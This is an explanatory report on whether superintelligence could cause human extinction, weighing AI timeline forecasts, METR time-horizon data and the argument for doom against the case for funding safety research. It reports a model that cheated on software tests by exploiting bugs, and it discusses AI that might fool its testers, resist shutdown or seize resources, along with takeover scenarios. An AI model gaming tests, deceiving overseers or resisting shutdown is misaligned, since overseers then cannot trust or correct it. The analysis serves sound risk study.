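# Whether superintelligence could cause human extinction within decades, and how far more research funding would reduce the risk

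## The claim and the case for funding research

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a future version, far more capable than people, could kill every human being. The leading AI companies are trying to build such systems. Some of those who believe this think it could happen within ten years, others within a few decades, and plenty of computer scientists think it will not happen at all. One proposed answer is to spend much more on research into making these systems safe. Whether a government or a foundation should pay for that research depends on how soon extinction could happen, how AI would cause it, and what past funding has achieved. People who agree on one of these questions often disagree on the next.

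### The terms

Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including science and planning. A program that outdoes every mathematician but could not run a company or plan a campaign does not qualify. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who deliberately left open how such a mind would work, as Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

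Extinction means the death of every human being, so a plague that kills nine people in ten would not count. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes, though they may live on. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone involve loss of control, but loss of control need not lead to extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes the two. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects that people who build superintelligence without better safeguards will "permanently lose control of it", and then adds only that "most people could die". Public argument tends to blur the distinction by calling both "doom".

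Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Suppose a company tells its customer-service software to shorten the average phone call, and the software learns to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. It does this without malice, because it is pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its owners had in mind. In Bostrom's well-known version, a superintelligence is told to make paperclips and converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Burden explains that asking for only one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown may not help, because the machine can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep counting, using as much of the planet as it can get.

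Safety research is meant to lower the chance that AI causes catastrophe. Alignment research is its largest technical part; the rest includes testing models for dangerous abilities and building restraints that would hold even if a model were misaligned. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. The two differ in purpose, but results from one sometimes advance the other.

### A weak claim and a strong one

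On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence calling for work against "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is the weak form of the claim: extinction is possible, and the possibility deserves serious attention. The signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. (By November 2026 Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* relates.)

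The organisers kept the sentence short on purpose. They explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). But the sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign it alongside someone who expects extinction. It is evidence that many well-placed people think the danger is worth real effort, though it doesn't specify what kind of effort or mention research.

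The strong form of the claim is that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, made this the thesis of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their colleague Aaron Scher put it more mildly in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that with current methods and understanding, superintelligence "would go catastrophically wrong".

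The strong form of the claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence in roughly the way developers build AI now. Research funding could help by producing better methods. If those methods can be developed in the time available, a person who accepts the strong form should want to fund them, and if not, they should want nobody to build superintelligence.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the core of the argument in 1965, although his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would design a still better one, which would do the same again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such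 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of what is now called alignment research tries to meet that condition.

In *Technological Singularity*, a talk given at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, by 2023. He named human extinction as one possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and similar thinkers at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". Burden, who is not hostile to the field, calls that scepticism reasonable for its time because nobody had yet offered a formal argument or observational evidence.

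More careful work began in the 2000s. Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI in 2000, at first to build a benevolent superintelligence, and only later turned its focus to the danger. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gathered the arguments in 2014 and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used a donation from Musk to make the first competitive grants dedicated to AI safety research, to 37 teams. Funders have supported the research on a significant scale for little more than a decade, so there is only a short record by which to judge it.

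### September 2026

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* traces the career of Jacob Coxon, who read Bostrom's book as a schoolboy in Oxford. He later spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic doing capability research on pretraining, the first stage of making a model, when developers feed it enormous quantities of text, images and code. On 8 September 2026, aged 27, he resigned from Anthropic and said on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

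Similar resignations had happened before, but this time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated the risk at more than one in ten within a decade and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints most of both texts. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

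The headline claim spread more widely than its qualifications. Hubinger wrote in the same exchange that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors, a newer term for Good's intelligence explosion. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon telling CNN that there is "no risk of extinction" right now. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

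Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks timing explains much of the gap, because by September most Americans had come to oppose the data centres that AI companies were building near them. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for what he said.

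The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. It also reports that 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. These results can help an adviser gauge what voters would tolerate, but not how large the risk is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* rightly warns against treating majority opinion as a proxy for reality.

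Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours incumbents. The charge does not fit Coxon well, since he told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). It is harder to rule out for people still employed at a company about to sell shares to the public, although "we have no plan" would be an unusual marketing message.

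For decisions about research funding, the remark in Hubinger's post about the missing plan is more useful than his probability. The remark describes work he directs, and few people are better placed to know. The probability is a personal estimate of an event without precedent, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that such numbers are not measurements.

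### Four positions on the money

Because of that missing plan, supporters of more funding argue that alignment is an unsolved technical problem. They say the field is young and small compared with the effort going into capability, so an extra researcher or computer should make more difference than in a crowded field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in 2023 for the level of effort the world has put into preventing nuclear war. Nolan says OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. If so, money could produce progress much faster than hiring allows, but this would mean relying on the models whose reliability is in question.

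MIRI's staff conclude from the same lack of a plan that nobody should build superintelligence. They think it will be built before researchers know how to make it safe, and that more grants would not change this. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, also wants a pause now, but his case does not depend on research being bound to fail. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the basic disputes about AI's abilities and motives to stay open until it is too late to change course, so waiting for better evidence would amount to a decision to go ahead.

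Sceptics object for different reasons. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the fear of a takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra, quoted in Gulf News, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" but wants governments to regulate. The psychologist Steven Pinker wants to keep AI safety separate from AI doom, and his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) first criticises a published scenario in which a superintelligence wipes people out with biological weapons in 2030 because they are in the way of its factories. Jacobin's *AI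 Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that the damage AI is doing now, in medicine and war among other places, should come first. Newport's and Jacobin's objections need separate answers, because a working superintelligence would refute Newport's, while Jacobin's concerns what else the money could do and would apply even if the extinction risk were real.

A fourth group thinks money helps only if development also slows down, which they call "pacing". Research takes time that a larger budget cannot always make up for, but a pause in which nobody does the research only postpones the problem. On this view, the value of a grant depends on a policy the grant-maker does not control. Coxon roughly belongs to this group. He objects to an attempt to "speedrun alignment" and has suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but he is optimistic that companies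 can coordinate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that making later AI safe takes more powerful AI, but he also favours slowing down, through both voluntary steps and binding rules. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace development.

### What an adviser has to settle

The order below matters, because a firm enough answer early on can make the later questions idle.

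1. When could superintelligence arrive? If it is a century away, most of the spending can wait. If it is two years away, much of it may come too late.
2. Would it kill everyone, and by what steps? The possible remedies depend on which step is the weak one.
3. How much weight should the published probabilities carry, given who produced them and how?
4. How much money, how many people and how much computing power go into safety research already?
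5. Has that research made AI systems safer in any way that someone outside the field could check?
6. How much risk would the next sum of money remove? The average over everything spent so far is a poor guide to this.
7. How much would that reduction be worth, and so what is the most that anyone should pay for it?
8. Could the money raise the risk, by helping developers build more capable systems sooner?
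9. Would slowing development do more than research, or does each need the other?

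## Estimating when superintelligence could arrive

Nobody can directly measure how far away superintelligence is, so forecasters start with a nearer milestone, such as an AI system that can do a month's programming unaided. They find a quantity that has been rising towards that milestone, extend the trend until it gets there, and add the time they think it would take to go from the milestone to superintelligence. Only the trend is based on much data. Forecasters choose the milestone and estimate the remaining time largely by judgement, and a small change to either can move the predicted date by years.

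### METR's time horizons

Most forecasters start from a trend in AI models' 50% time horizons, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI companies' models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This time is a measure of the tasks' difficulty, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

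METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays people with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less). Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

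p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

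Time horizons have still grown fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a study from that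 month that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a model, it needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so luck on a few tasks can decide the result. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited so many bugs in the test environment that its estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure.

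Checks by two outside statisticians suggest that the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That shift is tolerable for estimating dates, since it equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a more awkward problem, which is that equal multiples of human time do not always represent equal amounts of progress. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models needed little improvement to get from one to the other. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than going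 from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did poorly where success depended on judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

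### From sixteen hours to a year's work

To get from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours, a model's horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings. That takes about 14 months if each doubling takes four months and about 24 if each takes seven. Counting from METR's May 2026 reading, a model would reach a one-month horizon in July 2027 at the faster rate and May 2028 at the slower one.

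But a company that wants to replace its programmers will want more than 50% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses METR's chart to estimate Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. The table shows the same calculation starting from 4 hours, for a month's work and for a year's.

| Milestone | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
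|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, half the time | 16 hours | 3.4 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| A month's work, four times in five | 4 hours | 5.4 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours), four times in five | 4 hours | 9.0 | May 2029 | August 2031 |

The last row is close to a milestone that forecasters use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had assumed that AI could take over a leading company's programming once its 80% horizon reached three years. In April 2026 he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the trend unchanged, this brought the milestone forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

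Even at the fast rate, AI would not complete tasks that take a person a year with 80% reliability until 2029. Anyone who forecasts fully automated research for 2027 must therefore assume that a lower threshold is enough or that doubling times will keep getting shorter.

A system that can do a year's programming is still not a superintelligence. The table also doesn't adjust for how tidy METR's tasks are. A new employee could start on them without knowing the company, the code or the customer. METR found that AI agents (models that carry out a task step by step with software tools) did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use. Time horizons in those areas also grew exponentially, but from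 very different levels.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Doublings could get shorter because AI now helps to build its successors. The recent four-month pace already reflects any help so far, so the estimated dates become earlier only if that help keeps growing.

The companies report large gains, but their figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave those answers very little weight. Writing code 12 times faster may not speed up research by as much,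 because researchers may spend the time saved waiting for experiments to finish.

A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) was not the reason. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

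There are reasons to discount this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and that different choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up.

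By contrast, METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, although it wasn't confident of that. It also thought Anthropic had been too cautious in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

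OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of real research tasks that agents finished on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Agents therefore had a higher success rate on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. This means that, at success rates between 23% and 35%, the length of task agents could complete more than doubled in seven months, provided staff gave them similar work throughout, which OpenAI cannot guarantee.

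Success rates varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. It also gives OpenAI's own estimate of frontier progress, 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. That is an acceleration of about a sixth.

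Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks figures like these undermine the famous charts. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also says OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

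The first part of his objection would delay the projected date by only 20 months at the fast pace or 35 at the slow one, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Part of the gap may also come from how METR times tasks, since it uses people new to a project and an insider can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would add less than a year at four months a doubling. The second part would matter far more, because if horizons on real work are growing slowly, the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend. But his evidence for that is five months of data from one company, and OpenAI's numbers show brisk growth at lower success rates.

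Much of the dispute is about whether AI can learn research judgement, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. If choosing ideas takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, research could be at most five times faster until AI made the choices too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to apply to choices that take months to verify.

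In a METR experiment earlier in 2026, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. They could spend up to $10,000 on each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The volunteer who maintains the project thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many were unoriginal.

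### The dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group uses three milestones. A leading company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work, which makes it close to superintelligence as defined here.

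In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shifted their forecasts to much earlier dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast.

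Researchers gave later estimates in the largest survey of the field, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Source and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | When will an Automated Coder exist? | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
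| AI Futures Project, before METR's November report | When will a Superhuman AI Researcher exist? | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029; Lifland's median: about 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | The same, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| thezvi, quoting the same update | Will a Top-Expert-Dominating AI exist before 2028? | 35–65% |
| thezvi, his own view, after METR's report | Will a Superhuman AI Researcher exist in 2027? | Below 50%, but not far below |
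| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | When will machines be able to take over every occupation fully? | 50% by 2116 |

Definitions explain a good part of the spread. The survey's last two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart, so wording alone can move a median by decades. Both questions also cover physical work, such as laying bricks, which a machine can be superintelligent without being able to do. A machine that automates AI research need not even be able to run a company. But definitions don't explain why thezvi and the AI Futures Project disagree about a Superhuman AI Researcher, since they use the same definition and have read the same report. They differ over how far to trust a short run of data. The survey is also older, and its respondents answered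 before the first model trained to reason at length had appeared.

Some prominent statements contain no testable forecast. In his November 2026 warning, Alexandr Wang of Meta said that what people do over the next year would matter greatly, but he gave neither a date for superintelligence nor a probability. Common Dreams reports that he was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and that nobody had verified the proof. His post shows that the AI chief of a third large developer takes self-improving AI seriously, but it adds little to the evidence on when superintelligence could arrive.

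Soares and Yudkowsky decline to give a date for superintelligence, because it is much harder to predict when a technology will arrive than whether it will. They see no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, but think it could also be a decade away.

Past forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. Vinge's thirty-year window for superhuman intelligence closed in 2023 without it. Greenblatt thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025, but the best model then managed only two or three hours. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's estimate was well above that. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated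 AI capabilities (again)*.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November, they said that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so both statements may be true. But Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years after a single report, which makes it a poor basis for a ten-year budget. The errors have also gone in both directions, so a funder cannot correct for them by adding a few years to every forecast.

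### Three timelines for a funder

On the short timeline, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of 2028. This requires that the speed-up METR measured is real and keeps growing, that AI masters research judgement soon after it mastered coding, and that companies and governments do not slow AI development. A funder planning for this timeline would pay for people and computers that are ready now, because a doctoral student who starts in 2027 would finish too late.

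The middle timeline puts superintelligence between 2030 and 2035. It starts from the table's dates for when AI could reliably do a year's work, 2029 to 2031, and adds one to four years for untidy tasks and the last step. This assumes the trend doesn't stall, but it need not accelerate again. The trend could well slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent acceleration came from companies rapidly raising the small share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and that growth will ease in 2026 or 2027 once that share is large. This timeline would leave time to train new researchers and drop approaches that fail.

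On the long timeline, superintelligence arrives after 2040, if at all. Benchmark scores would keep rising, but real research would still be limited by judgement, experiments and money, and superintelligence would require something beyond today's methods. The 2023 survey's median estimate of 2047 fits this timeline, as do the views of sceptics such as Newport. Slow, basic work and new institutions would have time to produce results.

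Nobody has enough evidence to give precise odds for the three timelines. A funder who gave the short timeline less than about a 10% chance would have to disregard the only outside investigation of a leading company's research. A funder who gave it much more than 50% would have to rely on evidence that Anthropic redacted and on forecasters who held a different view in October.

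## Testing the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the reasoning behind the strong form of the claim. That reasoning takes several steps, and a reader who rejects any one of them can reject the conclusion. With the steps slightly rearranged, the argument runs:

1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. Training gives it goals that nobody chose.
3. Most such goals give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
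4. It is able to overpower people.
5. Nobody stops it in time.
6. Everyone dies, and does not merely lose power.

If every step of the argument up to and including the failure to stop a superintelligence is correct, it follows that humans would lose control, but the claim that everyone would then die needs separate evidence.

People could also kill one another with weapons that AI helped them make, even if the AI had no goals. According to Gulf News, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about superintelligence for years, thinks human misuse is the greater danger for the next year or two.

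Jacobin's objection about present harms does not address any of the six steps. Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this and found few. For instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

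### Whether anyone can build it

MIRI expects superintelligence mainly because it thinks nothing special happens to AI progress at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having beaten the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and passed every human player in three days. Computers also have physical advantages over brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and companies can build bigger machines by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain.

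Go is a favourable example, though. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Nobody can practise running a company that way, and in METR's November measurements, models were weakest where success depended on judgement. The Go result shows that machines can pass people quickly at tasks they can practise easily, but it is much weaker evidence about other tasks.

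Yann LeCun objects that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because learning mainly by predicting text leaves them with too poor a grasp of the physical world and too little ability to plan. He would instead build machines that learn how the world behaves and use that knowledge to plan towards set objectives, within guardrails. If he is right, superintelligence is further off, and some safety research on today's models may be wasted.

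But LeCun's alternative is no less worrying. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's careful analysis of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), focuses on systems that use models of the world to plan how to achieve objectives. LeCun's proposed machine fits that description better than a chatbot does. Its safety would depend on the guardrails, and so on whether developers can control which objectives it pursues.

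### Whether its goals would be wrong

Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it until it scores well, rather than by writing its goals. Carlsmith's concern is that this finds systems that behave well on a measurable test, while the developers neither control nor understand the objectives behind the behaviour. Two quite different goals can produce the same conduct in training and different conduct later. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception to avoid having children.

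Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care that killing everyone is wrong. An example from Carlsmith weighs against this view. A program built to lose at chess does not conclude that it ought to win as it becomes more intelligent. Similarly, a machine could understand human morality well enough to teach it and still have no motive to follow it.

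The chess example shows only that intelligence does not by itself produce good values. Training might still instil them, and Carlsmith gives reasons for some hope. Training hard against visible power-seeking may help a lot. Ordinary testing should expose many faults, and a company that sells a dangerous system risks lawsuits and regulation. He also argues that a system with imperfect goals is safe enough if it never seeks power in the circumstances it actually meets, some of which developers control.

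Those who expect the worst reply that a capable system could deceive its testers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes among its preconditions that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system might behave well because it knows it is being tested. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but calls it a fairly specific behaviour. The system has to care about what happens after the test, expect to gain from deployment, and fool people who are looking for this kind of deception.

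MIRI thinks a superintelligence is "very likely" to have the wrong goals, but Carlsmith is much less sure. Neither has evidence from a system far cleverer than its testers, because no such system exists yet.

### Whether it would seek power

Almost any task is easier with more money and computers, and a machine can't do a task once someone has switched it off. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

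A simplified example shows why some researchers think it is close to a mathematical truth that most goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, shutdown has a one in ten chance of ranking first, so carrying on is better for nine goals in ten. With 999 other outcomes, the share is 999 in 1,000. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems along these lines in 2021.

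Developers deliberately push models towards accepting shutdown, so the few goals that training produces are not a random sample, and a count of all conceivable goals is weak evidence about them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind, including Turner's.

Some goals also extend further ahead than others. A system that only has to file one tax return by Friday gains nothing from controlling a bank in 2040. The danger comes from systems with goals that extend over years. Companies have good commercial reasons to build those, since an agent that can run a long project is worth more than one that can fill in a form, so I would not rely for long on systems having only short-term goals.

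Without the theorems, a more modest claim remains: to help with some tasks, some capable systems will take resources or access that nobody gave them. Researchers no longer have to argue for this claim from first principles.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

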